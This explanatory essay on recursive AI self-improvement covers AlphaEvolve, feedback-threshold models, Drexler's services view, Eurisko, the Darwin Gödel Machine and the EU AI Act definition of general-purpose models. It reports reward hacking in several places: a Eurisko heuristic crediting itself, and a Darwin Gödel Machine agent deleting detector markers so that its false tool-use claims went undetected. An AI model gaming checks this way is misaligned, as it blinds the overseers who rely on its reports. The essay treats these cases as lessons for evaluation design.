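AlphaEvolve, like a Waymo car, uses a general model for a limited purpose. Gemini uses its knowledge of mathematics and programming to propose changes, but the surrounding software uses its text only to edit and score programs. Novikov and colleagues exclude any task that needs manual experiments, since the evaluator could not score it. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, says that calling such a system "general-purpose" is the opposite of the truth and that it is no more an agent than a desk calculator. The second criticism goes too far if an agent is anything that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, because AlphaEvolve makes a long series of changes to improve a score.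 However, those changes don't affect Google's products until someone deploys the result.

AlphaEvolve can also change one part of its own procedure. In an optional mode, the language model suggests instructions for its own prompts, and the system evolves these in a separate database. AlphaEvolve does not change the scorer, which the user writes. Some other programs can alter much more of their own code.

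### AlphaTensor, a narrower predecessor

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind adapted from AlphaZero, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers. This calculation takes up much of the computing time in neural networks. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the ordinary way takes 8 multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

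*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for better ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move subtracts a simpler array, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the player tries to reach an array of zeros. Each move also loses the player one point, so the highest-scoring game gives the method with the fewest multiplications. The paper's system, AlphaTensor, plays with a neural network and tree search, as AlphaZero plays chess, but it usually has more than a trillion possible moves and considers only a sample of them.

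AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve later evolved a search program that found a method using 48 multiplications, which works for ordinary and complex numbers.

The practical value of the 48-step method is doubtful. Davis points out that it uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the method needs between 50 and 144, more than the 49 that Strassen's method needs.

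The larger difference between the two systems is in the actions they can take. Every move AlphaTensor can make is a step in a multiplication method, so it could never write a rule for scheduling jobs in a data centre. According to Davis, DeepMind has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end. AlphaEvolve edits code, so it can express a solution to any problem that has an automatic scorer. Google tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Davis notes that Google described only the problems with improved answers, and did not report how much human effort or computing the results required.

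### Google's figures

The following results are Google's own claims. The first four come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, and the last two come from a follow-up, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Result that Google reports |
|---|---|
| A kernel (a small, heavily used routine) for multiplying matrices in Gemini's training | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
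| A rule for assigning jobs to computers in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average |
| FlashAttention, a routine in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| The engineering work of speeding up kernels | Days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort |
| Rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory | Found in two days instead of months |
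| A circuit for Google's AI chips | Built into the next generation of chips |

Davis found the 2025 engineering results impressive but could not assess them in depth because Google had given too little detail. Google did not quantify the circuit's benefit in either announcement. The follow-up describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next chips, so AlphaEvolve's influence on hardware may have grown since 2025.

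### How much a faster part can save

The kernel became 23% faster, but training became only 1% shorter because training involves many other operations. If a part takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

saving = f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the saving is 0.187 × f. For this to equal 1%, f must be 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5.3%. (If Google meant that the kernel takes 23% less time, f is about 4.3%.) A 100-day training run would then take 99 days. A second improvement of the same size would save only another 0.8 days, because the kernel already takes less time. If the kernel took no time at all, the run would still take 94.7 days.

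The AlphaEvolve results are valuable to a company with Google's costs, but they are a very small part of the progress in AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, they save 1% in a little over three days. The paper also cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which adds 0.7% in about two days.

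Speeding up other parts would save more, and AlphaEvolve can work on any part that people can write a scorer for. But there is a limit to how much each part can be sped up, so continued progress also requires new ideas about what to compute.

### When gains feed back

A better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better, and AlphaEvolve can then improve Gemini's training again. Suppose a gain of one unit leads to a further gain of r units, which leads to r² units, and so on. The total S is

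S = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

Everything after the first 1 is the same series multiplied by r, so S = 1 + rS, which gives S = 1/(1 − r).

| Fraction that returns, r | Total from one unit of gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If r is below 1, feedback increases the gain, but each round adds less than the last and the effect eventually dies out. At r = 1 each round adds as much as the last, and above 1 each round adds more. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore has little effect compared with raising it from 0.9 to 1, which would keep the gains from dying out. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumed, in effect, that r would be large enough to sustain the process.

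Google has not published a value of r for AlphaEvolve. The limit on the kernel suggests that r would fall quickly if AlphaEvolve worked only on the kernel, because each round would have less time left to save. The formula assumes that r stays constant across rounds, which is unlikely over a long period.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI research as a whole. By self-sustaining acceleration they mean that progress in AI keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing for training. Their model uses these quantities:

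- A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing, A doubles.
- Ȧ is the rate at which researchers and AI systems add to A.
- C is the capability of AI systems.
- ε(Y, X) is an elasticity, the percentage change in Y when X rises by 1%.

Algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which tends to be low once the easy ideas have been found. The product is the feedback through AI, in which better methods make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better methods. The threshold is 1 because A grows at the rate Ȧ/A, so a 1% rise in A speeds up growth only if Ȧ rises by more than 1%. In an invented example, if the first term is 0.4 and the two elasticities in the product are 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 and growth slows down. If AI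 became twice as useful for research, the product would double to 0.8, the sum would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more research effort. Studies of software and AI find the same when they leave out the feedback through AI.

To estimate where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

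1. **The return to research.** They assume that research effort has tripled each year, as algorithmic efficiency has, so 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency. This factor is 1.
2. **The effect of AI on research.** This is the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
3. **The effect of efficiency on AI.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the computing used in training adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. This factor is about 6.5.

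The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold rise over the same 16 points.

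If each index point adds 9% to research effort, 1% more effort would improve efficiency by 1% and raise the index by 0.065 points, which would add about another 0.56% to effort. This makes r about 0.56, and the total gain 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3%. On these assumptions, feedback already more than doubles the gain from extra research effort but does not sustain itself.

The true effect is probably smaller. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point. Faster staff also do not raise research effort in proportion, because research also needs computing for experiments. The fourfold estimate comes from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is based on a different model.

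The effect may also be growing, since a point gained today seems to help research much more than a point gained several years ago. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. The calculation gives better support for the claim that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining than for the claim that it could soon be, because it averages over more than a year and cannot show how fast the effect is changing.

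The third factor is also uncertain, because some evidence suggests that new methods help mainly when developers also use more computing power. If so, developers with a fixed number of chips would gain less and less from new methods, however quickly AI found them.

### A loop that needs only narrow ability

Cunningham and colleagues then split capability in two. Narrow capability, C₁, is the ability to improve algorithms, and broad capability, C₂, is the ability to do other useful work. The condition becomes

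ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

A system that was excellent at improving AI software but poor at law, medicine and conversation could in principle keep the self-improvement loop going, and this might have little effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

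A narrow loop may soon stall, however. Suppose training consists of two processes that take equal time, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as fast cuts the total time to 55% of the original. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5%, and no improvement can cut it below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a burst of progress that ends unless AI also begins to improve the other process. Some improvements also have their own limits. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

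They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with AlphaEvolve's kernels, and less with designing new kinds of network. But those new designs may be what keeps progress from stalling.

A narrow loop could also become broader if a system designed only to raise test scores found a method that lets AI learn new tasks from very little data, since this would improve broad capability as well. The specialised system could then contribute to general intelligence without being general itself, though people or other programs would still have to apply the method.

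### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold. He uses a reproduction number, like the one for a disease that gives the average number of people each patient infects:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the boost that more capable AI could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. For AlphaEvolve, χ would depend partly on how many of its proposals pass Google's checks and reach the next Gemini.

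In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2, so R starts at 0.75. As AI improves, more of the boost survives and R rises to about 1.06. Then research gets harder, and R falls back to about 0.75 by the time AI is halfway to the limit of current methods. AI reaches that point in 12.9 years, compared with 24 years with no feedback. When a is only 0.5, R never reaches 1, but AI still gets there 2.7 years sooner than with no feedback. Burtsev chose these values to show how the model behaves, so the dates are not forecasts.

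The model adds several points to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues:

- **Fast progress is weak evidence of self-amplification.** More money and computing speed up research without changing R in the basic model, so progress can be fast while R is below 1. It can also be slow at first when R is above 1.
- **Development cycles limit the pace.** With R = 1.2 and a half-year cycle, a gain can grow by at most 20% every six months and needs almost two years to double.
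- **Laboratories can amplify one another's gains.** Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.6 alone, and half of every gain also reaches the other. Their combined number is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the pair crosses the threshold although neither does by itself.

The last point weakens any conclusion from a single company's figures, since researchers change jobs and laboratories copy one another's published methods.

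Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also expect limits to end any runaway growth. They argue that growth in finite systems typically follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. But they add that nobody knows where the levelling off would begin for AI research. It could begin before AI matches people at research or long after.

### Many services instead of one agent

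In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's former Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that recursive improvement does not require a machine that rewrites itself. Different AI services could each do part of the work, such as suggesting designs, writing software, testing it or monitoring it in use. Together they could produce better services, including ones for developing AI. He called the eventual result comprehensive AI services.

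He argues that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, and therefore the parts of AI research that people still do. In the meantime, partial automation can make later automation faster. A translation program does not need to be able to build other translation programs, so developers can keep the software that does a job separate from the software that improves it. They can also test a stable product thoroughly before releasing it.

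AlphaEvolve fits this description well. It improves kernels, schedules and circuits without changing itself, and Google's staff apply the results in the next round of training. In 2019 Drexler expected that people would still be needed for some time to define what automatic searches should look for, and AlphaEvolve's users still do this.

One weakness of the argument is its first premise, that AI will eventually automate every human task. It follows easily that AI will automate AI research, but the premise assumes much of what the argument needs to establish. Research may include tasks that are hard to divide, such as deciding which problem is worth a year of work. If specialised services cannot do those tasks, the rest of the research will be delayed.

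A different objection is that people may build general agents anyway. A company coordinating hundreds of services might prefer one system that could do the whole job, and the services would make such a system easier to build. Drexler accepts that advanced services would make general agents possible. He claims only that improving AI does not require general agents. That claim is easier to defend, but it offers less reassurance about what companies will do.

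The services may also be less specialised than they look. AlphaEvolve performs better with a better general language model, so its progress depends partly on progress in general AI. This counts against the idea that AI could improve itself through narrow models alone. It is consistent with Drexler's view, though, that even a translation service could use broad knowledge of the world for a limited task.

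Finally, improvement could become too fast to manage even if no service had any goal beyond its own task. If a set of services crossed the threshold together, people would have less time to test each new version.

### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' reports from 2026 provide a partial test of Drexler's view. Cunningham and colleagues collect these figures, all of which come from the companies themselves:

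| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of their productivity with Claude | About 4 times as high |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
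| OpenAI | Share of research computing that goes to AI models writing code within the company | 100 times as large after six months |

AI clearly does a growing part of the work, but none of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. An engineer who adds eight times as much code may not have made eight times as much progress, because some of the code may be long-winded or unimportant. Even if all of it were useful, the other parts of the job would limit the gain. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would become only about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/8)). However fast coding became, the whole job could not become four times as fast unless coding had taken at least three quarters of the time.

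OpenAI's figure may also be smaller than it sounds, because a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. The increase still shows that OpenAI found this use of computing worth expanding very quickly.

The result for research decisions is more relevant, because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that might resist automation. The model did better than people 64% of the time, which is a real improvement on 50%. But it did no better in about a third of cases, and a single bad decision can waste a long experiment.

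Tests of separate skills show a similar unevenness. In the companies' own reports, recent models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. An optimisation problem usually has a score to improve, while debugging may require working out what is wrong before there is anything to measure. This pattern is consistent with a burst of progress in the parts of research that computers can check.

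The reports support Drexler's expectation that AI would take over AI research one task at a time, with people still involved. They give less support to his picture of many specialised services, because the companies use general models such as Claude for most of the work these figures cover. AlphaEvolve, the most specialised of these examples, is also built around a general model.

Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. A 2025 METR study asked how likely it was that growth in effective computing (the combined effect of more computing and better methods) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among experienced forecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Clark's estimate and the study's lower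 ones could both be right, since a system might build its own successor without speeding up progress.

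## Programs that rewrite themselves, from Eurisko to the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but it can change very little of its own procedure. A few researchers have built programs that work on their own rules or code, hoping that each improvement would help with the next. None of the programs they got running could change every part of itself, and the fixed parts help explain how far each one got.

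### Eurisko

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that looked for new mathematical concepts. AM used many heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose promising topics and rate its results. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM apparently reached its limit because it could not discover heuristics for the new fields it found. Eurisko stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so one heuristic could examine and alter another (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*).

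One of Eurisko's heuristics had worked many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with such a record. Eurisko therefore changed an "and" to an "or" in the successful heuristic's conditions. The new version passed a first check for relevance more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After a trial period it kept one, a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, which slightly changed Eurisko's own method of improvement.

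Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to represent the game. Eurisko then simulated battles, compared the winning design with the losing one and turned the differences into rules for the next design. Most human players entered about 20 large ships, each with one huge weapon. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. After five exchanges the enemy had no ships left.

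The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982. Most of the old designs were useless by then, but the general heuristic of choosing nearly extreme values still worked.

Lenat contributed a lot to these wins. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours, or roughly 100 times in all, he deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

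### What stopped Eurisko

Eurisko could alter its heuristics and the categories it used to describe them. It could also edit the program that decided what to work on next, but these edits always caused bugs. Lenat blamed the bugs on Eurisko's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

One of Eurisko's new heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko could have edited any safeguard in its ordinary code in the same way, so Lenat created a small protected section that the rest of the system could not modify.

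He attributed Eurisko's limits to the language in which a program's ideas are written. AM expressed mathematical concepts as short pieces of Lisp code, and Lisp suits mathematics well. A small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. Heuristics took much more code, sometimes over a page for a single condition, and similar changes almost always ruined them.

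To fix this, Lenat divided each heuristic into dozens of short, labelled parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and useful changes became common again. But Eurisko needed about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics it found, so the language for describing heuristics had to keep growing. In elementary mathematics, 500 hours of work produced 200 interesting concepts but no powerful new heuristics specific to the field. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had left little to find there, or that his way of representing mathematics was too rigid.

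He admitted that the explanation was circular, because he had drawn it from the same experiments it was meant to explain. It is still more informative than the fact that progress slowed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, records that AM did not fulfil its apparent promise and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared. Lenat later turned to Cyc, a vast collection of hand-written general knowledge, after finding it laborious to encode each new field for Eurisko.

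### The Gödel machine

Eurisko kept a change if it seemed to work. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter test with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a problem solver that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its objective.

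The program that searches for proofs is part of the machine's code, so the machine can rewrite it too. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that one kind of theorem covers every level. A better way of searching for proofs needs the same justification as a better way of playing chess.

In principle, then, no part of the code has to stay fixed, but the proofs are hard to find. Suppose a programming agent could give itself a new tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that a tool that helps in one set-up may confuse the agent in another, because its value depends on how the underlying language model was trained. To prove that the tool would help, someone would have to derive the model's behaviour on future tasks from its billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to do that.

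More computing power also would not give a machine a general way to tell whether a rewrite is an improvement. Suppose a rewrite first runs some other program to the end and then doubles the machine's score. It is an improvement only if the other program eventually stops, and the mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang likewise prove that improvement is undecidable in general. A machine can still prove some changes correct, such as replacing a sorting routine with one that gives the same results in fewer steps. But if it accepted only proven improvements, it would have to reject most of the useful ones, and its proofs would be only as reliable as its assumptions about the world.

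### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a growing archive of coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system chooses an agent from the archive to be the parent.
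2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. Promising agents get more tasks, so that their scores are more accurate.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. The parent stays there too.

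The chance that the system chooses an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has produced four working agents gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has produced none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. This matters because a change that lowers the score at first can make a later improvement possible. The best agent's line of descent included two such drops in score.

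After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The original editing tool could only replace a whole file, but later agents could view selected lines and replace a single passage. They could also make several attempts at a task and use a language model to pick the best.

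The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the full test. Picking the highest of many scores on a small sample favours agents whose scores were partly luck, so the SWE-bench result, which comes from at most 200 tasks, may also be somewhat too high.

### How much the self-improvement added

The researchers also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures here come from the 50-task sample:

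| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most important for recursive self-improvement. In that run, the starting agent wrote every change and never got better at writing them, yet it still produced agents that scored 19 points higher than itself on SWE-bench. Letting improved agents write the changes added another 11 points, so most of the gain came from ordinary search.

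In the feedback series used for AlphaEvolve, gains of 30 points with feedback and 19 without it give an r of about 0.37 (1 − 19/30). The Polyglot figures give about 0.42. Test scores are a crude unit for this purpose, but both values are well below 1, the level at which the gains would sustain themselves.

Even the extra 11 points may not all come from better self-modification, because the better agents also used more computing per task. This is partly why a full run on SWE-bench, which took two weeks, cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for a run without self-improvement. More direct evidence of better self-modification is that 41 of the 80 new agents in a full run (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the starting agent wrote every change. The improved agents were apparently better at changing an agent without breaking it.

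Some of the improvements also worked with other language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the tasks in the best SWE-bench agent, compared with 19.0% in the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, which is weak support for the researchers' claim that the improvements generalise across models.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change

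The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their tools and working methods, but the language model's weights stayed the same. The tests and the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents were also fixed. The researchers note that an agent could in principle edit those rules or even the code for training its own language model, but they left both out because of the cost.

The run ended after its planned 80 rounds, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains. They expect the fixed language model to limit the system, since better tools can help a model use its abilities but cannot supply knowledge it lacks. The best agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, and worse than the leading private ones.

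In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to solve a problem with their language model, which sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not and made up the results. To detect this, they added markers to the record of genuine tool use and checked whether the model copied them into its text. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The false reports continued, but the detector could no longer find them.

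Lenat had found the same weakness in Eurisko's ratings. The researchers had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents, because agents cheated this way more often when they could see them. Hiding or protecting the scorer reduces the problem, but the scorer also depends on records that the program may be able to change. A system that can rewrite more of itself therefore needs more of its evaluation to run where the system can't alter it.

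### Later systems and whether their gains last

Newer designs relax some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also change the procedure it uses to modify itself, and its gains extend to more than one domain. An earlier system, Gödel Agent, can change its modification procedure too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task instead of between rounds.

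The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents differently, judging an agent partly by its clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 50% but its descendants average 45%, while agent B scores 40% and its descendants average 55%. A system that used only an agent's own score would choose A, but B is the better parent. This method is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, because it measures an agent's ability to produce good successors.

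Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops the evaluators along with the agents. This could stop agents from running out of useful tests, but it also puts more of the scoring inside the system, where a mistake could misdirect every later generation.

None of these changes guarantees that improvement will continue. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude from their review that current self-improvement loops consistently level off. When a language model criticises and revises its own answers, for example, the gains stop after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make its reasoning worse. The three researchers classify almost all current systems as weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework, and say that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

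That evidence is stronger for systems that judge their own answers than for those that run programs and check the results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, gains tapered off quickly when the starting agent wrote every change, but the full system kept improving for longer. Eighty rounds are too few to show whether the full system would have levelled off later. A convincing test would run a self-improving system for many more rounds and compare it with a version in which the starting agent writes every change, using the same amount of computing power.

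### A learning rule found by machine

Rewriting an agent's tools does not change how it learns. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how experience changes the network. AlphaZero's engineers chose its rule, and self-play never altered it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) explored whether a program could find such rules from data, and considered it an open question whether a program could replace even basic ideas such as the value function, which predicts future reward.

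A later project used two loops to discover a learning rule. In the inner loop, a population of agents learns many different tasks using the current rule. In the outer loop, the system adjusts the rule so that the agents learn more successfully. According to the abstract quoted on the site Briefly, the discovered rule determines how each agent updates its choice of actions and its predictions, and it outperformed all existing rules, including the best ones designed by people, on the Atari video games.

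The discovered rule also worked on games not used to discover it, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blogger's summary, adds that a rule developed on a more varied set of tasks was stronger still. This is evidence that the system found something more general than a method that only works on Atari games. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, report that the agents' predictions also captured a new kind of useful information, such as when a large reward was coming.

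The discovered rule changes the learner, but people built the outer loop, chose the tasks and defined success. The agents that learned with the new rule became better at games, but skill at Atari doesn't help anyone design the next learning rule. The process would become recursive only if the discovered rule also improved the outer loop.

### Why programming is different

Skill at programming can help a system redesign itself, unlike skill at chess or driving, because the programmer's tools are themselves programs. An agent that gets better at finding faults and editing files in other people's software can use the same skill on its own code.

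Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose programming because they define self-improvement as a coding task, so an agent that scores higher on coding tests should also be better at modifying itself. The larger share of working offspring supports this, though an agent can preserve its ability to edit code without improving.

Lenat gave Eurisko descriptions of 200 common Lisp functions, and it occasionally improved its own code by replacing one test for equality with a faster one. But most of its replacements were useless or caused bugs, because it had too little information about what a piece of code was for. A language model is trained on a great deal of code that people wrote for a purpose, so its changes are much more likely to make sense. A modern coding agent therefore has something like the good match between language and subject that Lenat found in AM, but for software in general.

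Programming is only part of self-improvement, because something also has to decide which changes are worth making. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model decided this, and its instructions included the researchers' hints about how to design good tools. Most of a coding agent's ability comes from its language model. Improving that model requires data, large amounts of computing and experiments whose results are hard to predict, so an agent that writes flawless training code could still choose a poor experiment.

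A coding agent is less narrow than a chess program, since it can run any command the computer will accept and its language model covers many subjects besides programming. Programming is the most plausible way for a specialised system to begin improving itself, partly because it is one of the least restricted specialities.

### Whether a system must understand itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that lasting self-improvement requires introspection, meaning the ability to simulate one's own operations and use the results to choose changes. They compare this requirement with the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves.

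Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine had two parts, a mechanism for building things and a tape that described the mechanism. The machine followed the tape to build a new mechanism, then copied the tape for the new machine. A similar method lets a computer program print its own complete text. Kleene's second recursion theorem, from the theory of computation, shows that programs can obtain and use their own descriptions in this way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself.

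The theorem shows that such a program is possible, but not that every self-improving system needs to be one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept this and call introspection a "candidate necessary condition" for complete and autonomous self-improvement. They judge that present language models have only partial introspection, because no evidence shows that these models can fully read or simulate their own weights.

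These programs support part of this argument. Eurisko had an explicit description of its own control program, but every attempt to change it caused bugs, so having a description is not enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could read all of their Python code but could not work out how their language model would respond to a new tool. They had to try each change and measure the result, so they depended on tests that people had written.

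But the agents did improve, with very little self-knowledge. An agent receives each proposed change as an ordinary software problem, which it can solve without representing the code as its own. The search for a better learning rule didn't require the agents to represent themselves either. In Google's use of AlphaEvolve, the engineers know how the parts fit together, so no single program needs a complete description of the whole. The introspection argument is therefore much stronger for one system improving itself without help than for a group of programs and people.

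Trial and error can also replace self-knowledge when trials are cheap. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the researchers could afford to discard the 39 of 80 new agents that no longer worked properly. A company could not afford to train 80 large language models and discard half. Predicting the effects of a change would save far more money there, but even a system with a complete description of itself could not always do this, because whether a change is an improvement is undecidable in general.

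## Where European law draws the line, and proposals to keep AI narrow

Coding agents specialise in one kind of work but can do almost anything on a computer, so it is hard to say whether they are narrow. European Union legislators still had to define the boundary, because their AI Act imposes special duties on companies that release general-purpose models. Some people want to go further and restrict the most capable general systems while leaving narrow tools alone. Both approaches need a reliable way to tell narrow systems from general ones, and both assume narrow systems are usually safer.

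### The legal definition

The EU AI Act, which came into force in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is competent at "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products that contain them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules for products depend on how people use them, while the rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the final use. If a company puts a general-purpose model into a product that only drives, as Waymo does with Gemini, the model is still general-purpose in law.

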